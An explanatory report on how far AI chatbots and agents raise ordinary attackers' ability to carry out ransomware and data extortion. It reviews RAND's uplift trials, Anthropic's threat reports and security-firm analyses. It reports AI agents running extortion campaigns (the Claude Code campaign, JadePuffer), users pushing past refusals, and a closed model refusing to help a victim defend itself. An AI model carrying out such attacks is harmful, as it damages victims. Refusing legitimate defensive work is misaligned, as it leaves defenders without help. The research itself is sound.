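# How much AI agents help ordinary attackers carry out ransomware and data extortion

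## How ransomware and data extortion work, and what uplift means

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. In data extortion, the attacker steals copies of the files and demands payment for not publishing them. Gangs often do both to the same victim. The victims are mostly organisations, but the attacks also harm people who depend on them. In May 2021, one attack cut Irish hospitals off from appointment data, and another, on the Colonial Pipeline, disrupted fuel supplies across the east coast of the United States.

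Criminals now use AI in ransomware and data extortion. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes a move from experiments to routine use during 2025, based on more than 750 cases that the security company's Unit 42 team handled that year. People disagree about how much the AI adds. These crimes already worked very well without it, so judging its contribution takes some knowledge of how criminals carried them out before.

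### From break-in to payout

In most attacks, the criminals start without a particular victim in mind. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes how criminals gather access to many networks, then look through it for organisations worth extorting. They scan the internet for devices with known flaws, try common or leaked passwords, send phishing emails, or spread malware that copies the passwords saved in people's browsers. Little of this requires new discoveries. After a vendor patches a serious flaw, code to exploit it usually appears on criminal forums within a week, and many organisations take longer than that to install the patch.

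Once inside, the attacker usually controls only one account or machine, which is worth little by itself. The attacker then tries to spread by mapping the network, taking over accounts with more rights, and reaching the servers that hold the valuable data and the backups. Attackers tend to do this with ordinary software for system administrators and security testers, which defenders cannot simply ban.

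The attackers then steal data. In Palo Alto Networks' 2025 cases, the median time from break-in to confirmed theft was two days, and the fastest quarter took 72 minutes or less. Encryption comes late in the attack and is often the first sign the victim notices. Most ransomware also deletes local backups, since a victim with good backups has less reason to pay. About 41% of victims in the Palo Alto Networks cases could restore their systems without paying.

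The attacker and victim then negotiate. Palo Alto Networks put the median opening demand in 2025 at $1.5 million and the median payment, among victims who paid, at $500,000. Its clients are large organisations, so smaller victims presumably face smaller sums. Many victims pay nothing, and in 2023 the NCSC and NCA already described the share who pay as "quite low".

Victims pay the ransom in cryptocurrency, which the criminals have to turn into money they can spend. They typically split it up and pass it through several exchanges, some of them complicit. Running out of money can shut a gang down. Conti, once among the dominant groups, temporarily disbanded in early 2022 after its leader apparently left with most of the funds and nobody could pay the staff.

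### What an unskilled criminal could already rent

One criminal does not have to do all of this. Developers write and maintain the ransomware. Affiliates rent it, carry out the attacks and share the proceeds with the developers. Initial access brokers buy stolen logins in bulk or scan for weak systems, check which ones lead into a real company, look up what the company is worth, and sell the access. By 2023 the rental arrangement, "ransomware as a service", was the most common model. It came with a web portal that produces a fresh copy of the malware for each customer, often a negotiation platform, and a leak site for publishing stolen data. The developers' cut had been around 45% and was falling because more groups were competing for affiliates.

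Competition also made the product easy to use. LockBit was the most deployed ransomware in the world in 2022, according to CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, which put part of its success down to a point-and-click control panel that opened ransomware to people with less technical skill. The joint advisory on LockBit that IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, hosts on its website lists subscriptions, upfront payments and a cut of profits among the ways affiliates paid. It adds that LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom themselves before sending the core group its part. (The gang also paid people to get LockBit tattoos.)

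The NCSC and NCA found stolen logins for most services on sale for under $100, password-stealing malware for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month, and tested access to a company, sold by a broker, for thousands. One ransomware family's source code was offered for as little as $2,000, and others had leaked and were free. The agencies also noted that writing ransomware is not technically challenging. A novice who gets working ransomware from an AI model therefore gains less than it looks, because they could have bought ransomware instead.

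Attackers could not buy everything they needed, though. Tom Tugendhat, then the UK's security minister, wrote in the white paper's foreword that wreaking havoc no longer took advanced knowledge of computing, but officials were more careful in the rest of the paper. They reported that many criminals are not experts in conducting attacks, and that the low-skilled groups that buy ready-made code seldom get large ransoms from big businesses and often lack the connections to join more profitable arrangements. Affiliates kept the larger share of a ransom because they did more of the work and brought more of the skill. The least skilled attackers, whom hackers call script kiddies, run attack code they could not have written. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, point out that script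 kiddies could not exploit even a known flaw until a better programmer had prepared the code for them.

People who could work out what to do next inside an unfamiliar network therefore remained scarce. If AI helps ordinary attackers a great deal, it is most likely to be with this task.

### Theft without encryption

Gangs have begun to extort victims without encrypting their data. Encryption appeared in 96% of Palo Alto Networks' extortion cases in 2021, 90% in 2022, 89% in 2023, 92% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. Other firms report the same trend, but their percentages differ widely. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt*, a 2026 article from the same company's response team, cites Google figures showing that data theft and extortion rose from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025. It also cites the cyber insurer Resilience, which found that extortion-only incidents rose from 49% in the first half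 of 2025 to 65% in the second. Each firm sees its own customers and counts in its own way, so the trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

In Palo Alto Networks' cases, these figures reflect more attackers skipping encryption, not more data theft. Attackers stole data in 60% of the cases in 2024 and 57% in 2025.

Unit 42 gives four reasons: victims restore from backups more readily, security software interrupts more attacks on their machines, thieves copy data faster, and fines and lawsuits have made exposure more expensive than downtime. US securities rules give companies four days to disclose and European privacy law gives them 72 hours to report, so an attacker can press a victim to settle before the victim knows what it has lost. Attackers sometimes misunderstand the law. NCSC and NCA observed that when LockBit used the threat of a fine to press Royal Mail, it missed that paying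 the ransom would not necessarily have spared the company the fine.

An unskilled attacker who extorts victims with stolen data alone can skip the encryption stage. The attacker doesn't need ransomware, a developer or a working decryption key, but still needs a way in, data worth stealing and a believable threat. Attackers can even rent the means to make that threat. Unit 42 describes "extortion-as-a-service", in which thieves use another group's leak site to pressure their victims.

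### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot answers in text, and the person using it has to type the command, notice if it fails and ask again. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can run the command, read the result and carry on through many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that produce text or images for people to review from agents that act on the world directly, with fewer chances for a person to intervene.

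One Palo Alto Networks case illustrates what text alone can do for a weak attacker. An extortionist had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for making money from it. A language model wrote a script with deadlines and pressure tactics, and the extortionist read it word for word in a video, in bed and visibly intoxicated. According to the company, the model made the threat coherent, but the threat still lacked technical depth.

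That help comes at the end of the attack, where help was never very scarce. An agent could in principle do the hands-on work in the middle, for which the criminal market had no cheap substitute, so evidence about chatbots transfers poorly to agents. RAND researchers have tested both on the same hacking challenges. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had people attempt the challenges, half with AI models to consult and half without. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the challenges to a coding agent, while the human in charge did little except deal with processes that had hung. People in the first test still had to be able to act on the models' advice, but that ability hardly mattered when the agent did the work.

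### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. The baseline is what the attacker would achieve using everything else already available, including search engines, bought tools and rented malware. A criminal who used AI to break into a network may have gained nothing from it, because they might have broken in anyway.

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to split people at random into a group with AI and a group without, as Aguirre and colleagues did with 157 participants, and compare how the groups do. The result can still look large or small depending on how the difference is calculated. Suppose that 2 of 100 novices complete an attack without AI, and 6 of another 100 complete it with AI. The uplift is 4 percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. Now suppose that among trained people the rate rises from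 40 in 100 to 50 in 100. That is an uplift of 10 percentage points, but only 1.25 times the baseline. Both calculations are correct, but trained people gained more in percentage points while novices gained more relative to their baseline.

Percentage points are the better guide to how many extra break-ins to expect from a given number of attempts. Ratios carry over more easily between easy and hard targets, but they balloon when the baseline is tiny, and with a baseline of zero there is no ratio at all. Real studies mix the two. Aguirre and colleagues report an 18-point gain in completion for novices on their easiest challenge, against 5 points for technical participants, and then give the gain in speed as a ratio, 2.2 times against 1.4. (Most of their estimates of completing an attack, and the ones for speed, were statistically insignificant.)

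The choice of baseline matters at least as much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer that promises to watch for "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and criticizes the developer for never specifying how much uplift is material. If "publicly available" excludes the brokers and rented malware, the baseline is narrower than what a real criminal can use. An experiment that gives its control group a search engine but no access to the black market will tend to overstate how much the AI helps.

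*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by building its baseline mostly from figures on real attacks, which already reflect the rental market. Much of the data comes from before criminals widely used AI. That kind of baseline gets harder to update each year because newer figures reflect more AI use.

### Four different gains

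People use "uplift" for at least four things, which Murray and colleagues keep apart as the factors in an estimate of yearly harm.

The worry about novices is that AI may increase the number of people able to attack by helping those who would otherwise have given up or never tried.

AI may also let each attacker launch more attacks, even if no new attackers join. Palo Alto Networks' negotiators dealt with one extortionist whose replies were unusually uniform in tone, grammar and turnaround time, which is consistent with templates or AI-written messages. An attacker who automates part of a negotiation can run more of them at once without any new skills.

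Most experiments with people measure uplift as a higher chance of success per attempt. With an AI agent's help, for example, the same attacker might send a more convincing email or get past an error that would otherwise have ended the attempt.

A successful attack may also bring in more money or do more harm, perhaps because the attacker can take on a larger victim. Murray and colleagues examine this by modeling two ransomware scenarios in which attackers have the same capability and use the same method, but target small companies in one and large companies in the other.

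AI can produce one of these gains without the others. If it draws in thousands of beginners, the number of attackers rises, but the average chance of success may well fall. Established gangs could run twice as many attacks even if a trial finds that AI barely improves anyone's success rate, and a doubling in recorded attacks could come from newcomers or from experienced attackers working faster. Much of the argument about whether AI's effect is "large" is between people looking at different items on this list.

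### How capable is an ordinary attacker?

Studies of uplift often place attackers on a scale of operational capacity, or OC, which RAND drew up in 2024 to work out how well AI companies must protect their models from thieves. It squeezes skill, money, headcount and infrastructure into a single line, and each level includes the abilities of the levels below. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint in full, come down to this:

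| Level | RAND's title | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person with their own infrastructure, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure, for several months | Up to $1 million |
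| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions with state resources, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion |

Ordinary attackers fall between OC1 and OC3. Murray and colleagues put simple phishing at OC1, data theft and extortion with purchased logins at OC2, and ransomware attacks on companies at OC3. A complete novice belongs at the very bottom of OC1, below the person described in the definition, who has at least some professional expertise. The famous gangs are at the top of OC3 and are hard to call ordinary, but the affiliates who rent their ransomware are often ordinary attackers.

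Renting makes the boundaries between the OC levels less clear. A stolen login at under $100 fits an OC1 budget, and a broker's access at a few thousand dollars fits an OC2 budget, so one person of modest means can attack with infrastructure that a syndicate built. Murray and colleagues also point out that the levels describe operations, and only by extension the people behind them. RAND's titles for the levels are examples, and the definitions take precedence. A teenager who used an agent to do what ten professionals do in several months would have carried out an OC3 operation.

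## The main views: a large change, a gradual one, or a gain for established gangs

Informed people hold roughly three positions on how much AI helps with ransomware and data extortion. Some think the gain is large, because an AI agent supplies skill that an attacker lacks. Others think it is incremental, because criminals already had plenty of victims and profitable methods. A third group agrees that the gain is real but expects experienced gangs to get most of it.

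Most of the 16 firms in a Reuters survey reported that break-ins jumped in October 2026 (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Most of the main arguments predate that jump, and some are more than a year old.

### One person doing the work of a team

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was early to argue that AI agents make attackers much more capable. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a data extortion campaign that one criminal ran with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month. Anthropic concluded that a single operator "can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team".

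Part of the argument is about skill. Investigators could once guess at an attacker's training from the complexity of the attack, because complex attacks took years to learn. Anthropic's team thinks that inference fails "when AI can provide instant expertise". Its clearest example was a UK-based ransomware seller who apparently could not have got the encryption working without Claude, but who offered packages for $400 to $1,200.

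The team found the same pattern outside ransomware. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. It used to train them for years first, which probably limited how many it could send. Anthropic found workers in engineering jobs who apparently couldn't write basic code without Claude. If AI removed that training limit, it might remove a similar one in extortion.

The rest of the argument is about labour. Gangs divide up the work because one person can't do it all in reasonable time. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives the example of sorting stolen files. Ransomware groups used to have dedicated "data warehouse managers" who took weeks to do this, and AI can now do it in hours. A criminal working alone would previously have had to spend those weeks sorting the files or negotiate without knowing what they contained.

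Anthropic's slogan about one operator and a team covers both the skill argument and the labour argument, which are easy to confuse. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, was more careful in an interview with The Verge that August. In the passage that appears in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, he said that one "sophisticated actor" could now do what had taken a team of them. His claim is about experts getting more done, and it doesn't establish whether a novice could have run the same campaign. The ransomware seller is better evidence about people without skill, but only for a product that novices could already buy.

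In November 2025, after disrupting an espionage campaign, Anthropic went further. It wrote that agents could do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" and that less experienced groups could "potentially" carry out attacks on that scale. The caution in "potentially" was warranted, because the spies had built their own software around Claude Code to link the stages of the attack, which a novice could not do quickly.

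The team had better data by June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account holder a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the person posed (including intent and technical skill), up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for real or potential harm. The share who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

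After technical skill was removed from the score, its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means that skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The paper concludes that the people who get the most from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. The riskiest people stood out because they used Claude for hands-on work inside victims' networks.

That supports the view that AI helps weak attackers, but nobody compared how these people performed with and without Claude. Claude itself rated their skill, based on their prompts and use of tools. The paper also acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the rise.

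The details of what people asked for are more informative, and they support the opposite conclusion. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to develop malware and other tools, which criminals could already buy. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, where skill was scarce. Guru and colleagues saw low- and mid-skilled people starting to use Claude in live operations in the second half of the year, though. As of March 2026, few of the criminals in this sample were getting the help that would matter most to a novice.

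The argument from cost is newer. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) described a hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 websites from late September and broke into about 100 companies, for around $5,000 in AI fees, or roughly $50 per breach and $4 per target. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that such prices change "the economics of exploitation". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said models had become better at both hacking and acting without a person.

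In 2023, access brokers were charging thousands of dollars, at least twenty times as much as a $50 breach. The two probably aren't worth the same to an extortionist, since the $50 leaves out the hacker's own time and setup, and brokers vet what they sell. But the price gap is wide enough that even much worse access could be a bargain.

Some security companies say AI agents could let novices carry out extortion attacks. In July 2026 Sysdig reported an attack, JadePuffer, in which an AI agent had apparently carried out the extortion. Crystal Morin of Sysdig said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially do something similar. In the same article, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, pointed out that the agent may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom and had encrypted the files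 so that they couldn't be recovered.

Anthropic has mixed interests here. Announcing that criminals used its product is unwelcome, but describing how much the product can do also partly advertises it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about cyberattacks that use open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's own. Sysdig sells protection against the sort of attack it found, while Ji and Chandrasekaran have no security product to sell. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and Anthropic can read what attackers typed into Claude, which almost nobody else can.

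### Why a profitable gang might not change

*Beyond the Hype* makes the fullest argument that AI increases attackers' abilities incrementally. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the commentary in July or August 2026. Will Lyne, a guest contributor, and Jamie MacColl, a senior research fellow at RUSI, wrote it in response to a story they blame on security marketers, in which AI lets in many new criminals and autonomous ransomware overwhelms defenders.

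Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals want money and have no interest in novelty for its own sake, so a gang whose phishing emails still work will keep sending them. It will innovate if a new method raises profits, or if better defences have made its old methods less profitable. They compare most gangs to "badly run tech startups".

This is plausible, but it doesn't settle how quickly criminals will adopt AI, because lower costs also raise profits. If an agent really can break into companies for $50 each, a greedy and unimaginative criminal has a good reason to use one. The premise implies slow adoption only while AI is expensive or unreliable compared with what gangs already do, which seems to describe 2025 better than autumn 2026.

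In Lyne and MacColl's account, ransomware became a big criminal business in the late 2010s using techniques that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Gangs had changed how they did business. They went after organisations instead of individuals and had people run each attack by hand. They also specialised, organised themselves a bit like companies, took payment in cryptocurrency and built brands so that victims would trust them to keep a bargain. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter in the same way, by changing how gangs make money from the access they already have.

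Two items on that list don't fit the conclusion well. Cryptocurrency was a new technology, and gangs took it up because it solved their payment problem. Running each attack by hand takes skilled labour, which an agent might replace. The history is good evidence that new attack techniques didn't cause the boom, but it can't show that cheap skilled labour would have made no difference, because the gangs never had any.

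Lyne and MacColl's argument rests mainly on the claim that so many organisations are badly defended that the supply of potential victims is "effectively unlimited". They conclude that access was never the constraint, so making it easier won't produce many more successful extortions. They therefore discount the fear that models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, will give criminals many new victims. As evidence, they cite the Cl0p gang, which used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data relating to more than a thousand victims at once and then seems to have struggled to deal with them all.

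An anecdote from October 2026 fits this rather well. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli security firm Sygnia, told Reuters about an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang. The gang replied, according to Claims Journal, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

The claim about victims is therefore persuasive for a large gang but much less so for a novice, because a badly defended company is a potential victim only to someone who can break in and find their way around its systems. Cl0p's trouble also suggests how AI could raise a gang's income, since an agent that read the stolen files and answered the victims would relieve that bottleneck.

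Lyne and MacColl also expect AI to matter first in what gangs do after stealing data. Gangs have long stolen whole databases that they didn't have the staff or the English to read, and AI could pick out the documents that would worry a victim most. It could also help gangs sell old data. A criminal marketplace for such data, Leak Bazaar, opened in March 2026, and gangs have plenty to sell. When the UK's National Crime Agency disrupted LockBit in 2024, it found that the gang had kept files even from victims who had paid.

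The last premise concerns how criminals have actually used AI. Leaked chats from the Black Basta gang show members discussing ChatGPT for phishing, debugging code and checking stolen email addresses, uses similar to those of an office worker. Lyne and MacColl say that in the JadePuffer case a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack. They conclude that AI makes some steps more productive but does not change the business model.

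Black Basta's members used a chatbot, so their chats are weak evidence about agents. The lack of reports of gangs using agents successfully is slightly stronger evidence, but outsiders can rarely see whether an attacker used AI at all.

Lyne and MacColl say that AI is "not (yet)" reinventing cybercrime, but that people shouldn't dismiss the idea of autonomous ransomware. They consider wide use of agents unlikely "unless existing methods significantly decrease in profitability". That may already have been happening by July 2026, when Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, reported that fewer victims of data extortion were paying and that two linked gangs were using AI to hack more often to make up for the lost income.

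A bigger gap in the argument is that it is mostly about existing gangs. People with a proven method may well stick to it, but a novice doesn't have one, so the slowness of LockBit's affiliates to change is a poor guide to what a newcomer with an agent will try first.

RUSI sells no security products, though like any think tank it competes for policymakers' attention. It published the commentary before the attacks of October 2026, so its claim that there was little sign of change applies to the summer.

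### How Sophos's position moved

Sophos, a British security company, held a similar view in October 2025. Rafe Pilling, its director of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025) that AI use was the "exception, and not the norm" among ransomware gangs. The reasons were much like RUSI's. Older tactics were cheap and still worked, and AI tools were expensive. Tony Anscombe of ESET, another security company, attributed this to "so much low-hanging fruit".

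(On the same day, the security firm ReliaQuest reported that 80% of the ransomware rental groups it watched offered automation or AI tools to their customers. The two claims are compatible. A gang can put a feature on its control panel without many affiliates using it, and "automation" covers a lot.)

Pilling didn't expect this to last. He thought the next generation of ransomware criminals would be AI natives who would try to automate everything and be "better at the [AI] tech, but worse at the ransomware" until they learned. He thus answered the question about newcomers that Lyne and MacColl leave mostly open. His forecast also anticipated JadePuffer's mix of skilled hacking and bungled extortion by about nine months.

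By June 2026 his own team had found an active ransomware group using AI, which he discussed in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). In a later article, iTnews Asia's *Sophos*, he described attacks as becoming "faster, more automated and more capable". So Sophos has changed its view of how much criminals use AI.

Sophos still doesn't think the attacks are different in kind. Its *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes an attack by an agent and says that "AI did not change what exploitation looks like". The intruder still exploited a flaw, stole logins and reused them, and Sophos says that existing detections picked it up. Sophos sells those detections, so it has a commercial reason to report this. But security vendors can profit from alarm as well as reassurance, so you can't predict someone's view from the fact that they work for one.

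Others reached much the same view in 2026. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarised research from around the August Black Hat security conference, which found that attacks had grown in speed and scale but used the same methods. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress and sells nothing, wrote in November that AI lets attackers "magnify the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks". Its report, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), also describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign that February. But GAO took its examples from industry reports, so it isn't a fully independent check on the vendors.

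If AI agents let people use existing methods that they couldn't use before, the uplift is large even though defenders see nothing new. So, at least for this question, "the same methods, faster" shouldn't be taken as a reason for calm, though it often is.

### More for those who can already collect

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, took a position between these two in December 2025. Its *LLMs & Ransomware* reported "measurable gains in speed, volume, and multilingual reach" but no new category of attack. Competent crews worked faster and could attack more kinds of system in more countries.

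Language is the best example for the view that established gangs gain most. A Russian-speaking thief looking through a Turkish company's files may not know that "Fatura" means "invoice". A model can search for financial documents in Turkish, German or Arabic even if the thief can't read those languages. This help is most valuable to attackers who already have many stolen files and a way to charge for them.

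The researchers also looked at the campaign that had led Anthropic to say one person could match a team. They thought a typical well-resourced ransomware group could have managed each step by itself, but that the automation needed far fewer people. Anthropic's team doesn't really dispute that. The campaign was a large gain in capability compared with what a lone criminal could do, but compared with an established gang it mainly reduced the staff needed. One group of researchers calls it a fundamental shift and the other an acceleration largely because they are comparing it with different kinds of attacker.

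SentinelLABS only partly supports the view that gangs gain most. Its researchers also wrote that barriers to entry were falling and that new entrants were reaching "functional capability sooner". They acknowledged that little was known, with most of the evidence coming from AI companies' own reports and, more rarely, from victims who found traces of AI use. They warned against concluding from a handful of cases that a revolution was under way.

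Uren (2026), *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare on 17 July 2026, makes the stronger case that AI benefits established gangs. Uren concludes that technically minded criminals use AI to hack, while sophisticated ones "use it to negotiate". Lone hackers with AI had broken into Mexican government agencies and a string of companies, but then struggled to turn the access into cash. JadePuffer's ransom note gave an example address from Bitcoin's documentation as the payment address. Meanwhile, groups with a record of getting paid were using AI to study what they had stolen and press victims harder. One of them, FulcrumSec, first demanded $25 million from the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Another, DragonForce, had advertised AI analysis of stolen data as a service, according to SC Media UK.

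An extortionist's income is the number of break-ins multiplied by the share of victims who pay and the average payment. Suppose AI gives a gang and a novice 50 extra break-ins each. If one in five of the gang's victims pays and one in fifty of the novice's does, the gang collects ten extra ransoms and the novice collects one. If AI also raises the share who pay, the gang gains more from that too, because it is negotiating with more victims.

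This reasoning works for attackers' income but not for the harm they cause. If a novice encrypts files without keeping the key, the victim is worse off than one who can recover their files by paying a competent gang. JadePuffer would therefore count as a failure by ransoms collected but not by organisations damaged.

Uren's examples also don't quite show that *established* groups gain most. FulcrumSec only started around September 2025. By its own count, it has breached 25 organisations, using simple techniques, and Uren says it didn't need AI to hack. It does have a way of getting paid, which it built within a year. If other newcomers can do the same, the older gangs' advantage may not last long. The linked INC and Lynx gangs, which were hacking more to offset falling payments, don't quite fit the slogan for a different reason, since they are established operators who use AI to break in.

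Uren, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has a slight commercial interest because his newsletter carries sponsorship, in that edition from a company called Sondera. SentinelOne sells security software and said that it had handled more incidents in October 2026 than ever before. That record is consistent with SentinelLABS's earlier advice to defenders to expect "incremental but rapid efficiency gains". But the forecast gives no number, so it is hard to prove wrong, and a quiet month would have been more or less consistent with it too.

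### What the disagreement turns on

The views disagree most directly on whether an untrained person can now complete an attack. Morin thinks so, and Anthropic's staff think that low-skilled people are at least getting closer. Walton and Uren look at the same JadePuffer attack and see mistakes that would have lost the criminal the ransom. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as completing an attack, because an agent may finish the technical work and leave its owner with no idea how to get paid. RAND's studies with novices and agents test the technical work, so they can settle only that part.

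Agents that supply missing technical skill would change little if skill was never the constraint, as Lyne and MacColl believe. If skill was what held criminals back, agents should bring new attackers, more break-ins and, before long, more ransoms. If the limit was handling victims and getting money out of them, break-ins could rise sharply while payments barely increase. It's quite possible that skill limits novices and staff time limits gangs, in which case each view is right about a different group of criminals.

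The rise in attacks in October 2026 may be a test of this, but only if AI caused it, as many in the industry believe. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told Reuters that he was wary of that explanation, because his firm was seeing a spike in minor intrusions while severe ones stayed level. Even if AI is responsible, the extra attacks could come from experienced criminals working faster, which would support SentinelLABS's view over Anthropic's.

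They also disagree about how much safeguards and better defence offset attackers' gains. Anthropic bans accounts and says it now blocks attempts at ransomware development and mass data theft on its most capable models as they happen. SentinelLABS expected the best gangs to move to open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them. The hacker with the $50 breaches combined models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with Claude Code. Safeguards can also hinder victims. Forlini reports that when an agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a closed model refused to help with the defence, and the company turned to an open-weight one.

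Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in late October that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence had "not sped up" (quoted in Lake, 2026, *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*). Yang thinks the gap could be temporary if AI learns to install urgent patches without interrupting the systems it protects. Guru and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, after a difficult transition.

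## Trials with people: does AI help novices complete an attack?

Researchers can test directly whether an untrained person with AI can carry out an attack. They give volunteers the same hacking tasks on practice systems, let half of them use AI, and count who finishes. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes an early version from June 2023. People of varying technical experience played cyber war games with help from either ChatGPT or search engines. RAND's trial, by Aguirre and colleagues, is the most relevant to ordinary attackers. Its results suggest that the chatbots of 2025 helped novices somewhat, but it had too few participants to confirm this.

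### Why assign people at random

People who choose to hack with AI may be more motivated, better with computers or quicker to try new tools than people who don't. Any of these traits could make them more successful even without AI. So if AI users break into more systems than other people, that alone doesn't show that the AI helped.

Deciding by coin toss who gets the AI avoids this problem. Keen and skilled people then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with traits that nobody thought to measure. Any difference in results comes from either the AI or luck. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck usually produces and judge whether the actual difference is larger.

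Trials of AI can lose this protection in ways that drug trials mostly don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which offers 33 guidelines for researchers, warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI, making it look less useful than it is. (Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so even participants who follow the rules may get some help.) A developer may also update the model during the trial, so that early and late participants use different versions. The guidelines advise researchers to keep the model version constant and check which tools each participant uses. They also recommend treating a single trial as evidence about particular people, tasks and models, not about AI in general.

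### What RAND did and found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people, some novices and some with a technical background. Only half could use AI. The models, which they used as chatbots, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours.

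The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that took the participant through an attack from beginning to end. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

On the easiest attack chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and the differences in completion generally weren't either.

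The speed figures are less reliable than the completion figures because they cover only people who finished, and the coin toss made the groups comparable only at the start. If AI helped some weak novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they probably lowered the AI group's average speed, so AI would speed up a given novice by more than 2.2 times. With so few finishers, though, the true figure could easily be lower.

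The results for the harder chains don't rule out a low success rate. Suppose that none of the roughly 78 people with AI had finished a particular chain. The true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, because at that rate a group of 78 would have no successes about one time in twenty. That would be one success for every 25 attempts, or 200 hours of work at eight hours per attempt. A patient criminal who expected a large ransom might consider that worthwhile, even if a student would find it hopeless. The trial does show that these chatbots didn't make the harder attacks easy.

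Refusals by the models also made participants less efficient, according to Aguirre and colleagues. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those people (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured AI with its safeguards on, so a criminal using a model with weaker safeguards might gain more.

### How an 18-point gain can be insignificant

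A result is "statistically insignificant" if luck could plausibly have produced it. Even a large gain can be insignificant if the groups are small.

If RAND's 157 people had divided evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. Call it 40, and suppose that 30% of novices finished without AI and 48% with it. These are illustrative numbers, chosen to give an 18-point gain. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two groups typically varies by luck, is

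√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which is 21 points here. So it runs from about −3 to +39 points. At the bottom of that range, AI slightly hinders novices. At the top, it more than doubles their success rate. Because the interval includes zero, the result is insignificant.

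A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If AI raised novices' success rate from 30% to 48%, a trial with 40 people per group would get a significant result only about 39% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which would take about 110 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter threshold for new causal claims (a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05). Reaching 80% power at that threshold would take about 190 people per group.

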